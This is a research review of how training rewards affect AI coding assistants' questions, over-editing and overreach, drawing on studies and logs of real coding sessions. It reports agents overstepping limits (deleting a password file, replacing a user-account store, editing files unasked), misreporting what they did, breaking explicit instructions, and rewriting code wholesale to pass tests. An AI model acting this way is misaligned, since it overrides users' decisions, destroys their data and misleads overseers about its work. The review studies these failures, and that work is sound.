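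If U is the test score, asking which duplicate record to keep in the earlier example is worth 0.57 − 0.285 = 0.285 before subtracting its cost, and asking about the wording of the comments is worth nothing. If U instead measures what the user cares about, the question about comments may be worth asking. Which questions the assistant learns to ask therefore depends on how well the training reward approximates what the user cares about.

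Pranav M R and colleagues built their reward from detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details. The researchers then withheld between one and fifteen of these, and a model wrote a short request from the rest. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the "recovered utility":

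u_rec(y) = Σ w_i χ_i(y) / Σ w_i, summed over the withheld details

χ_i(y) is 1 if the assistant's description satisfies detail i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the detail's importance. The researchers set every weight to 1 in training, so the reward was simply the share of withheld details that the assistant recovered. It included no term for friendliness or for the number of questions.

The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the withheld details and the trained model 78.2% when each asked one question per detail and a simulated user always answered. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. Training had clearly improved the model's questions but not its guesses. It did not teach the model when to stop asking, because the model never chose how many questions to ask during training. When it could choose, it tended to ask too few and recovered fewer details.

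The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed 456 sessions, using both the trained and the untrained assistant. In each session, participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered up to fifteen questions, stopping whenever they wished. The trained assistant's questions raised the similarity between the description and a reference description by an average of 0.035, compared with 0.018 for the untrained assistant's. With the trained assistant, participants also answered fewer questions (2.8 instead of 4.9) and finished about a minute and a half sooner. But each exchange required more reading and writing, so the trained assistant's conversations contained more words overall.

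This is strong evidence that a reward for the outcome can lead an assistant to use a person's knowledge better. But the reward covers only the details the person left out. The researchers instruct the assistant to preserve the details already in the request and assume that it does. Suppose a description has ten equally important details. The user states six, and the assistant recovers three of the other four, for a reward of 0.75. If it also changes two of the stated details, the finished description satisfies seven details instead of nine, but the reward is still 0.75. Heavy losses of stated details would probably have lowered the scores in the study with people, which compared results with the complete description and photograph, but the training itself did not protect against them.

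Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that clarifying questions may support authorship, because the user's answers determine part of the result. They cite Max Kreminski's phrase "the dearth of the author", which describes generated work that contains many decisions but comparatively little human intent. Their study did not measure authorship or ownership. Its participants were trying to reproduce a photograph in front of them, so their answers described what it showed. A person planning her own picture would often have to decide what she wanted, and the researchers acknowledge that preferences in real work can be uncertain or change.

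### Training with and without a reward for interaction

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained copies of Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, with different rewards. The tasks were to find the functions in a software project that needed changing and to answer difficult research questions. The researchers shortened the requests until important details were missing, cutting the average software request from 194 words to 11. A simulated user knew the original request and had a preference about the conversation, such as being asked one question at a time or none at all.

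One version received a reward only for task success. Another also received rewards for asking questions that were easy to answer and for following the user's preference. In the table, the "low effort" score is the share of sessions that placed little burden on the user. A wrong solution delivered without any questions counts as a heavy burden.

| Task and training | Task score | Low effort | Preference followed |
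|---|---|---|---|
| Software: original model | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Software: success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Software: all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| Research: original model | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Research: success only | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| Research: all three rewards | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Training on success alone made the model better at both tasks, but it followed users' preferences less often than before training, by 12 points in software and 17 in research. The burden on users hardly changed. Adding the other two rewards reversed the decline in following preferences and barely lowered the task score. The copies started from the same model and trained on the same tasks, so the different rewards likely explain the different results.

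The result fits the prediction that training on success makes an assistant less likely to respect wishes that the score ignores, but the wishes here concerned only the conversation. For example, users wanted questions in Italian, in capital letters or without commas. None of them wanted to keep a function they had written, so the experiment measured something close to takeover, but not takeover itself.

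Rewarding success may not be the only cause of the drop. When Sun and colleagues rewarded success and low-effort questions but not compliance with preferences, compliance in the software task fell even further, to 47.3%. An assistant may neglect whatever its reward leaves out, even if the reward covers more than the artifact.

Their results suggest that an assistant can ask too many questions when its training doesn't reward sparing the user's time. In preliminary runs without the bonus and penalties for question effort, the model asked 4.65 questions per session, and only about half were good. With them, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. These runs may still have included the reward for following preferences, which sometimes called for at least three questions, so they don't isolate the effect of the success reward, but they don't support the idea that such training simply silences an assistant.

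Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the fully trained model, its original version and GPT-5. The trained model asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants judged the number about right in 79%. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original version and 3.79 for GPT-5. But they criticized its fixes as over-engineered, with extra options and changes in behavior, so an assistant can ask often and still do more to the code than the user wanted. The study did not include the success-only version.

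The effect of a success reward on question-asking also depends on whether questions get credit for a good result. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models in simulated settings that included travel planning and guessing games. In a game where the assistant must guess what the user is thinking of, a question earns no immediate reward. Training collapsed when each message received only its own immediate reward. It worked when every message shared in the credit, and it worked best when the score for the whole conversation also favored early progress. Qian and colleagues had first trained the models to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, which gave them some initial skill at interacting.

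An assistant may hardly ask questions at all if its training lacks a suitable reward. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a search assistant correctly chose to clarify in 3.7% of the relevant cases when it was trained without a reward for choosing the right type of response, and in 83% when it was trained with one. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about images, found that clarifying questions got worse without a reward for addressing the ambiguity.

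A success rule can also require an assistant to ask questions. In *StateAlign* (2026), an agent that acts before getting information it needs from the user scores zero, even if it guesses correctly. This removes one weakness of rewards based only on the finished artifact. The designers still decide in advance what the agent needs to know, so they would have to include a user's wish to keep her own code.

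Rewarding an assistant for asking questions can also fail. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) describes an assistant that earned a reward for each attribute the user specified. The assistant learned to ask broad questions that made little difference to the result. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewarded a model for holding back an answer when a problem lacked necessary information. When the training included too many such problems, the model held back on every request.

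### Being asked and deciding

Even a well-trained assistant that asks often can leave the user with little control, because the assistant chooses the questions. In the NLTK conversation, the assistant asked about things that could affect whether the function worked. A user who cared about the layout of the code would have had to bring it up herself, and she might not have realized that the assistant was choosing the layout for her.

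A question also limits the answer. *CollabLLM* gives "Should I maintain an engaging tone in the conclusion like the introduction?" as an example of a helpful question. It gives the writer a say in the tone but assumes that the assistant will write the conclusion. The paper's standing instruction also encourages multiple-choice questions, which save the user effort. Such questions suit someone who wants to hand over the writing, but a user who wants to write the conclusion herself has to reject the question instead of answering it.

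It also matters what happens if the user doesn't answer. SWEET-RL's web designer asked whether the user had a name for the agency and offered to suggest one otherwise. The offer is reasonable, and many users would welcome it, but it means the assistant chooses the name if the user says nothing. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, half of the sessions ended after three or fewer answers out of a possible fifteen. The assistant settled whatever remained open by writing a description that the participant never saw.

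## Code repairs that pass the tests but rewrite the user's code

A person who asks for a code repair already has a program that usually works for the most part. Researchers can count how much of that program remains after the repair, which makes code repair a good way to study how a success reward affects a user's existing work. Zhu and colleagues, who recorded the sixty-line repair of a one-line bug, built a test to measure this and then trained a small model with several different rewards.

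### Measuring the unneeded part of a repair

The test uses 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. The researchers planted one or two bugs in each solution, for example by swapping "<" for "<=" or shifting a list index by one, and kept the broken program only if it failed its tests. They therefore knew a minimal repair for each program, which was to reverse the bugs. The functions average about ten lines. Half of these repairs change a single token (a unit of Python such as a name, an operator or a bracket), and none touches more than two lines.

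The main measure is the excess edit distance:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the corrupted program, G is the known repair and M is the model's repair. The distance d between two programs is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. Comments and formatting don't count.

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The known repair replaces that token, so d(G, C) = 1/100 = 0.01. A model replaces the same token and adds 30 tokens of input checks. That is 31 changes, and the longer of the two programs has 130 tokens, so d(M, C) = 31/130 ≈ 0.24 and the excess is about 0.23.

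A second measure, added cognitive complexity, estimates how much harder the program has become to follow. Each branch or loop adds a point, with extra points for nesting. If the 30 new tokens consist of one "if" inside another, they add three points, one for the outer "if" and two for the inner one.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, without knowing which models wrote them, to test whether these numbers match programmers' judgments. In the decided cases, the majority found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review 95% of the time and more faithful to the original 97% of the time. Comparisons based on added complexity matched the developers' judgments only about 70% of the time. In a separate audit of 100 repairs with high excess, an annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and legitimate alternative fixes in 17. The other four were unclear.

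### Changes nobody requested

The table shows four of the models tested and the average over all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Newer releases have since overtaken all four models. The "plain" request was "Fix and complete my function." The other request added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

| Model | Pass rate, plain | Excess, plain | Pass rate, keep code | Excess, keep code |
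|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| Average | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

Models differ greatly in how much code they add, even when fixing the same bug. Zhu and colleagues gave twenty models five attempts each at repairing the program that GPT-5.4 had expanded by sixty lines. Among the models that passed every time, the typical repair added between two and sixty lines, depending on the model.

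To see what the extra code does, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs that had an excess of at least 0.5. One repair can have several labels.

| Type of over-editing | Share | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Adds broad checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solves the task again in a different way |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changes outputs or side effects |
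| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adds features such as richer plots |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adds backup resources or fixed data |

Contract drift is the most worrying type for a user. In one case, a function wrote processor measurements to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also changed the function to collect the measurements and write them as a single list. The tests still passed, but any other program that read the file line by line could stop working. Labels from different models agreed least on contract drift, so its share is less certain than those of the other types.

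Some of the excess may come from a fair reading of the request. The plain version is to "complete" the function as well as fix it, which a model could take as a request to add what seems to be missing. The longer version, which leaves less room for that reading, lowered the excess in all 50 settings and cut the average added complexity by 26.6%. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50, by 2.3 percentage points on average.

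A reward for passing tests favors rewriting only if rewriting makes a pass more likely. Here the models passed slightly more often when they rewrote less, so over-editing doesn't seem to improve the scores of models like these.

More reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, didn't reliably reduce unnecessary rewriting. It helped some models slightly but made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. Larger models weren't consistently better either. In one family of open models, the excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 in the version with 32 billion. Harder bugs didn't necessarily lead to more rewriting. Of the bug types that the researchers singled out, errors in slice bounds, which determine where a section of a list starts and ends, had both the highest pass rate (87%) and the largest excess (0.353).

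*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found that models can pass the tests while editing more than they need to. It used a different measure, the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both passed the tests about 76% of the time, but that share was 72% for Claude and 40% for GPT, even though both had instructions to edit as little as possible. Extra attempts, with or without test results, raised pass rates but didn't make the edits more precise. The paper's explanation is that models respond to a failed test by rewriting more broadly instead of using it to find the fault.

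An instruction to preserve code is also less dependable than the first table suggests. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, using real bugs from Java projects. The pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the average edit grew slightly, from 143 to 149 characters.

### A reward for small repairs

Zhu and colleagues then tried to train the habit away. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs. For testing, they used 20 kinds of bug that had not appeared in training. The reward for a repair was:

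- 0.1 − e if it passed the tests, where e is the excess edit distance
- −0.2 if it failed

A passing repair as small as the reference scores 0.1. The repair with 30 tokens of input checks had an excess of about 0.23, so it scores −0.13. A passing repair with an excess of 0.3 scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, the same as a repair that doesn't work, and any larger rewrite scores lower. GPT-5.5's average excess under the plain request was 0.299, almost exactly at that point.

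Scoring a working program below a broken one suits a user who would rather have a bug in code she understands than a working function she has to learn from scratch. Someone whose website is down would prefer the working program. Since e counts only changes beyond the known repair, the rule doesn't penalize a long fix when the bug needs one.

The researchers compared this reward with versions that left parts out:

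| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Correctness and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

With the full reward, the excess was about a quarter of the excess with correctness alone. The pass rate was also higher, but the difference was only 19 programs out of 400 and could be chance. The edits-only reward did well on correctness because of an artifact of this data, in which programs very close to the reference repair are nearly always correct.

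Training the model on examples of minimal repairs worked less well than reinforcement learning. It then fixed 93% of the familiar kinds of bug but only 46% of the new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept its general ability. On real Java bugs, its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%, and its average edit shrank from 52 tokens to 35.

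### Before and after training on correctness alone

The comparison of rewards shows that a penalty on large edits works. It doesn't show whether the correctness reward made over-editing worse or left it unchanged, because that depends on how much the model over-edited before any training.

An appendix to the study reports a pass rate of 74.5% and an excess of 0.089 for the untrained model. That excess can't be compared with the 0.189 after correctness-only training to show that over-editing doubled, because it comes from a separate experiment in which every program had exactly one bug and no correctness-only model was tested.

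Another of the study's results allows a rough estimate of the missing figure for the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues also used the full reward to train a version in which only a very small set of added parameters could change. On the same kinds of new bug, this version had an excess of 0.166, and versions with larger sets had a lower excess. Since this reward pushes the excess down, the untrained model probably started at 0.166 or higher. If so, correctness-only training left the habit roughly unchanged. That would not be surprising, because the model seems to have had little left to learn about passing these tests, so rewarding it for passing them would have had few chances to change its other behavior.

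Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, tested two open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, before training, after training on correctness alone, and after training with an added penalty for large edits. The training data, number of steps and other settings were the same for both rewards. The tasks were in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The last column counts repairs that passed the tests and changed no more lines than the reference repair.

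| 7-billion-parameter model | Correct | Correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Python: untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Python: correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Python: correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| Verilog: untrained | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Verilog: correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Verilog: correctness and small edits | 68.7% | 68.1% |

In Verilog, the share of the model's correct repairs that were minimal fell from nearly two thirds before training to one in eight after training on correctness alone. The smaller model's share also fell, from 63% to 43% in Python and from 74% to 39% in Verilog.

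This is the best evidence so far that a reward for the finished artifact can itself increase over-editing. The reward didn't favor large edits, and the last row for each language shows that the model succeeded just as often with small ones. Ke and colleagues think the model made large changes to "hit" a correct solution without locating the bug. That is plausible for small models on programming exercises. Each task came with a description, so a model that couldn't find the bug could rewrite the function from the description and often pass. Rewriting would then have raised the pass rate early in training, and the reward did nothing to discourage it once the model was rewriting routinely.

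Results across languages support the idea that rewriting is a habit. After correctness-only training on Python, the 7-billion-parameter model also rewrote more when repairing Verilog programs, without fixing more of them. It repaired 49% of the programs, down from 57% before the training, and its share of correct and minimal repairs fell from 36% to 11%.

A rewrite can break code that worked, as one of the Python exercises shows. The function takes a number as text and should round it to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero. The broken version handled the text carefully but had two branches swapped. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole approach, and its version mishandled negative halves and failed on empty text, which the original had covered. The model trained with the edit penalty only swapped the two branches back.

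The penalty that produced this restraint was small. In the best setting for Python, a failed repair scored 0 and a correct one scored between 0.95 and 1, depending on how the size of its edit compared with the other correct attempts at the same problem. A working rewrite therefore always scored higher than a failed repair, which was not the case under the reward Zhu and colleagues used. The penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts at a problem succeeded. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so when they all pass, only edit size distinguishes them. The penalty also needs no reference repair, so it is easier to use on code from real projects.

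Imitation, the other cause that Ellis and colleagues suspect, made edits smaller in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Training DeepSeek-Coder on 1,535 pairs of broken and corrected programs reduced its average edit on the Java bugs from 143 characters to 94, with almost no change in its pass rate. The corrected programs kept much of the original code, so the model could learn to do the same. The researchers then trained the model on the prompts as well as the corrected programs, ordered the examples from small edits to large ones, and gave double weight to the tokens that the broken and corrected programs shared. Together, these changes cut the average edit to 81 characters and raised the pass rate from 6.1% to 10.1%. Without the double weight, the figures were 111 characters and 8.3%. Training on programs that experts wrote from scratch might well have a different effect.

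All the training experiments used small models. The developers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have not described their training rewards in enough detail to explain why one model rewrites so much more than the other. A correctness reward, human raters' preferences, or the code in the pretraining data could each be part of the reason.

### Edit size and the user's choices

An edit penalty discourages unneeded changes by grading choices that would otherwise go ungraded, such as variable names. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write the same functions and then edit one another's work. Olmo3, a small open model, renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" in another model's function, although the task didn't call for it. Four of the five models generally made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code, in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven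 of those differences were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that each model pulls unfamiliar code toward its own style. A person's code is also unfamiliar to a model, although the experiment did not include any. A reward that multiplied test success by a score for similarity to the original halved the size of Olmo3's edits.

The size of an edit is still a poor guide to whether it overrides someone. For example, a shop owner might ask an assistant to fix a rounding error in a function that gives free shipping on orders over 50 dollars. The fix requires changing one token out of 100, but the assistant also replaces ">" with ">=", which changes the shop's policy so that orders of exactly 50 dollars qualify. If no test covers that amount, the excess is 0.01 and the reward under Zhu and colleagues' formula is 0.09, just short of the maximum. If the assistant had instead renamed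 a variable that appears twelve times, the excess would have been 0.12 and the reward −0.02, even though the rename would only have been a nuisance.

Other rules score an edit by where it falls. *AiXapply* (2026) trains a model to merge a suggested change into a complete file, and its reward penalizes errors outside the target region more than flaws inside it. That suits a user who has agreed to changes in only one place. It would not have protected the shop's owner if the comparison was on the line she had asked the assistant to repair.

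Trimming a finished patch has a similar limit. *TRIM* (2026) looks for the shortest version of an agent's patch that still works, so it needs no reference repair. But if the agent replaced the user's method with another one, the shortest version may still contain the replacement. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) suggests this problem is common, since it traced most unneeded code to the fix itself rather than to leftovers from debugging.

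In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents tended to change it anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then left some half-fixed bugs alone. Telling them to fix the bug or abstain worked better. In a post about the work, ETH SRI Lab says this is because the instruction makes abstaining count as success, and argues that a lasting solution requires different training.

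A long edit can be what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a readable version of a tangled function has agreed to lose most of the original, and a model that strongly prefers small edits would not give her what she needs. Zhu and colleagues deliberately exclude such requests from their study. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) shows that rewarding the opposite preference is also difficult. A bonus for suggesting several edits at once raised the typical number from 1.33 to 1.41, but offline tests estimated that users would accept fewer of the suggestions, and the team concluded that such bonuses should be removed.

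The repair experiments also leave out any conversation with the user. The model receives a broken function and returns a repaired one. It isn't told what the function's supposed owner cares about, and it can't ask. A developer might welcome sixty lines of input checks or find them intrusive, and she could say which in a few seconds.

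## Overstepped limits in real coding sessions

Developers object when a coding agent goes too far, and many of their conversations with agents are public. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, which store the files and history of software projects. These developers were working on their own projects, so they had something to lose when an agent ignored their choices.

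### Finding episodes through objections

The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026 and come from users of two logging tools, SpecStory and Entire, who saved their chat histories in public repositories. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor, and the rest in a command-line terminal, where users tend to give agents broader tasks.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may only make sense alongside an instruction in the third. It was told to record an episode only if the developer had corrected the agent or pushed back, and to quote the conversation as evidence. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each claim, which cut the number of episodes from 29,896 to 16,118. Two researchers then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

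About 15% of the rejected records, or roughly 2,060, were criticisms of an agent for doing something unrequested when the developer had not visibly objected. Some of these developers probably welcomed the extra work. Others may have missed it or quietly undone it. The final count excludes all these records, so it omits takeovers that nobody mentioned. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead uses automated judges with detailed definitions of particular behaviors, such as overselling success, to evaluate 8,600 transcripts.

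### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.3% | Breaks an explicit instruction |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | Acts on a wrong interpretation of the request |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.6% | Misstates what it has done |
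| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | Writes incorrect code |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | Misunderstands the project or the fault |
| Self-initiated overreach | 10.2% | Goes beyond the request |
| Execution error | 2.9% | Runs a malformed command or uses a tool wrongly |

The 38.3% figure for violated constraints includes more than takeovers, so it is not a takeover rate. In one takeover, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In other cases, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop, so they violated the constraint by consulting the user too much.

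In one example of misread intent, an agent built infinite scroll for a developer who expected separate pages. The request had left an important detail open in 44% of the misread-intent episodes, so many of them are probably honest misreadings that didn't override any decision the developer had made.

Self-initiated overreach is the closest of the seven forms to takeover. It includes agents that add unrequested infrastructure to a narrow task and agents that treat a question as permission to edit, like the one that changed a presentation's proportions when the developer had only asked about a slide. There were about 1,640 such episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions, and nearly two fifths of them were also labeled as misread intent.

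The researchers also labeled the apparent cause of each episode. They attributed 2.4% of episodes, about 390, to an agent following its default practice instead of the developer's explicit preference. For example, agents told to keep a script minimal added checks for data that was already validated. These cases fit the definition of takeover well because the developer had stated a choice and the agent replaced it with one that would be reasonable elsewhere.

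### The cost and the repair

In 90.5% of episodes, the only visible harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversible damage, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted help setting up passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing users' data, and the agent's next changes would have deleted the store again.

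*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. A collection of known incidents can show how bad the worst cases get, but not how common such incidents are.

Only 9.3% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.5% of those resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Agents corrected themselves in 3.0%, and developers took over the work in 5.5%. The method inflates the 91.5% figure because it doesn't count errors that an agent notices and repairs before anyone complains. Developers took over more often after overreach, in 13.3% of visible resolutions, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove.

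Chat logs are a poor record of losses that emerge slowly. A developer who accepted an unfamiliar design and could no longer explain it a month later would count as satisfied unless she complained in the conversation.

### Fewer episodes and a larger share of broken rules

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares for overreach, wrong diagnoses and faulty code shrank. These changes went in the same direction in editors and terminals, although the decline in overreach was not statistically significant in terminals.

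Constraint violations can become less frequent even as they account for a larger share of episodes, if episodes become rarer. For example, if episodes fall from 10 to 5 per hundred messages while the share involving a violated constraint rises from 30% to 50%, violations fall from 3 to 2.5 per hundred messages.

Tang and colleagues conjecture that training rewards favor correct code and finished tasks, which could be one explanation for this pattern, but they can't test this with their data. The logs don't show how companies trained the agents, and the SpecStory files don't record which model was used. In the SWE-chat files, which came from Entire, 94.9% of the labeled responses were from Claude models, so there was too little variety to compare models.

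Overreach became a smaller share of episodes, which also fits the explanation poorly because tests of the finished code don't usually measure whether an agent exceeded its task. Developers might also have started writing more rules for their agents, which would give the agents more to break even if their training had stayed the same.

### Pushback and discarded code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger and newer set of the sessions logged with Entire. By September 2026 the set contained almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 developer messages. Tang and colleagues used 5,785 sessions from an earlier version, so the two studies are not independent.

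Developers pushed back in about 46% of their messages to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. It stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. One developer asked it to update a project's introductory file, but it began running installation commands. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Pushback includes reports of broken code and corrections that supply missing information, so most of it may be unrelated to takeover. For instance, the agent could not have prevented a complaint about a crash by asking a question. Baumann and colleagues also used language models to label the messages, and they warn against taking the labels at face value.

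The step in which an agent leaves its planning mode and starts work makes up 0.1% of its actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Many developers seem to wait to see the plan, then change it before the agent edits anything.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer eventually committed (saved to the project's history). Developers in these sessions pushed back about as often as those who wrote some or all of the code themselves. Even in these sessions, the most common type of user kept a stable goal and made precise corrections to how the agent carried it out, so people can let an agent write nearly all the code and still want to make the decisions.

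Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits. Developers deleted most of the rest, and in an audit of 100 deletions, the code did not reappear in any form in 92 cases. Deleted code could be an overstep, a failed attempt or an experiment that had served its purpose, so the deletion rate doesn't measure takeover. The survival figure is probably too high, because the tool does not capture a session if the developer abandons all of its output.

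### Developers' control and sense of ownership

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others. All 13 kept some control over how the agent wrote the code. Nine reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions closely, and two rejected software packages the agent proposed installing.

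The last of the 13 wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project's structure. Without being told to, the agent then modified a file he was editing. "Well, that's not nice," he said. This was a minor but clear takeover, because he had begun the work and given the agent a different job.

Eight of the 13 developers said agents might do more than asked, for example by creating extra files or rewriting entire sections. To guard against this, developers kept each instruction small. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Another described a complete feature in one message but ended by telling the agent to do only the first step.

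The survey respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI-related projects, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most developers. Even so, half mentioned directing the requirements and design themselves, which suggests that people can like agents a great deal and still want to keep control of those choices.

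People with less experience of agents had more trouble controlling them. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students use both GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. The students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions also took half as much of their time with the agent, 12.5 minutes compared with 25.1.

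Despite this, the students were not significantly more satisfied with the agent, and they tended to prefer Copilot for future use. One found OpenHands "a little hard to control". Another had not expected it to create ten files of more than a thousand lines each, and a third asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. But the researchers had chosen the tasks, and the students typically pasted in their instructions, so the agent had few of the students' own decisions to override. The study is therefore better evidence about understanding and control than about ownership.

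In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an assistant acts without waiting for a request. Eighteen programmers used three versions of a tool called Codellaborator and rated how disruptive each was on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 1.6 to the version that responded only to prompts and code comments, and 4.6 to one that also offered help and edited code on its own initiative. The third version did the same but displayed a cursor to show where it was working and allowed separate conversations about particular lines. They rated it 3.8.

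One participant recalled the assistant asking which of them should write an import statement, the line that loads a library. The participant chose to write it. In the participant's retelling, the assistant replied, "Great, I'll do it," and then wrote the line itself.

Another said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt" and that the AI was ahead of them in understanding the code. Others felt they were losing control or no longer understood what they had made. One disagreed, saying that many people work on the same code in industry, so it matters little who types it. Another said the result was "not my code" but would still love to have such a tool at home.

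These remarks come from interviews after tasks of up to 30 minutes, and the study reported no ratings of ownership. The questionnaire covered control, but ratings differed significantly between versions only for disruption, awareness of the assistant's actions, and whether it felt like a tool or a partner. The interviews are therefore only suggestive evidence that some users feel less ownership when an assistant acts unasked.

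### Other possible causes

All three versions of Codellaborator gave the assistant the same pair-programming instructions but differed in when it could act and how it showed its work. A product's design can therefore affect how much control people feel they have, regardless of the reward used to train the underlying model. Several other factors could also cause overreach in deployed agents.

Tang and colleagues attributed 15.4% of episodes to instructions that left too much open, as real requests often do. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model trained by the makers of the Cursor editor, includes a benchmark drawn from their engineers' own sessions. The median request is 390 characters, about a short paragraph, and the median reference solution changes 181 lines, so an agent has to make many choices itself. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues,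 2026) examines boundary violations when instructions for operating live software systems are incomplete, a setting where a wrong guess can do serious harm.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, directly tested the effect of a clearer request. Their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, gives agents harmless tasks and checks whether they change anything or read sensitive information without the request authorizing it, explicitly or implicitly. In one task, the agent must tidy a folder of five files. Two are obviously trash, but another holds the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the password file too.

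The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, overstepped in 15.8% of scenarios without the passage and 3.9% with it. GLM-4.6, also running in Claude Code, overstepped in 17.1% without the passage and in none with it.

This is good evidence that leaving the limits unstated can cause overreach, but the size of the effect depends on the scenarios. When the researchers also varied the style of the request, the files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits may therefore protect a developer much less than the first comparison suggests.

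Products made a larger difference. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four products on a set of 500 scenarios. The table shows how often each combination of model and product overstepped, and the last column gives the share of tasks completed in each product.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
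| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
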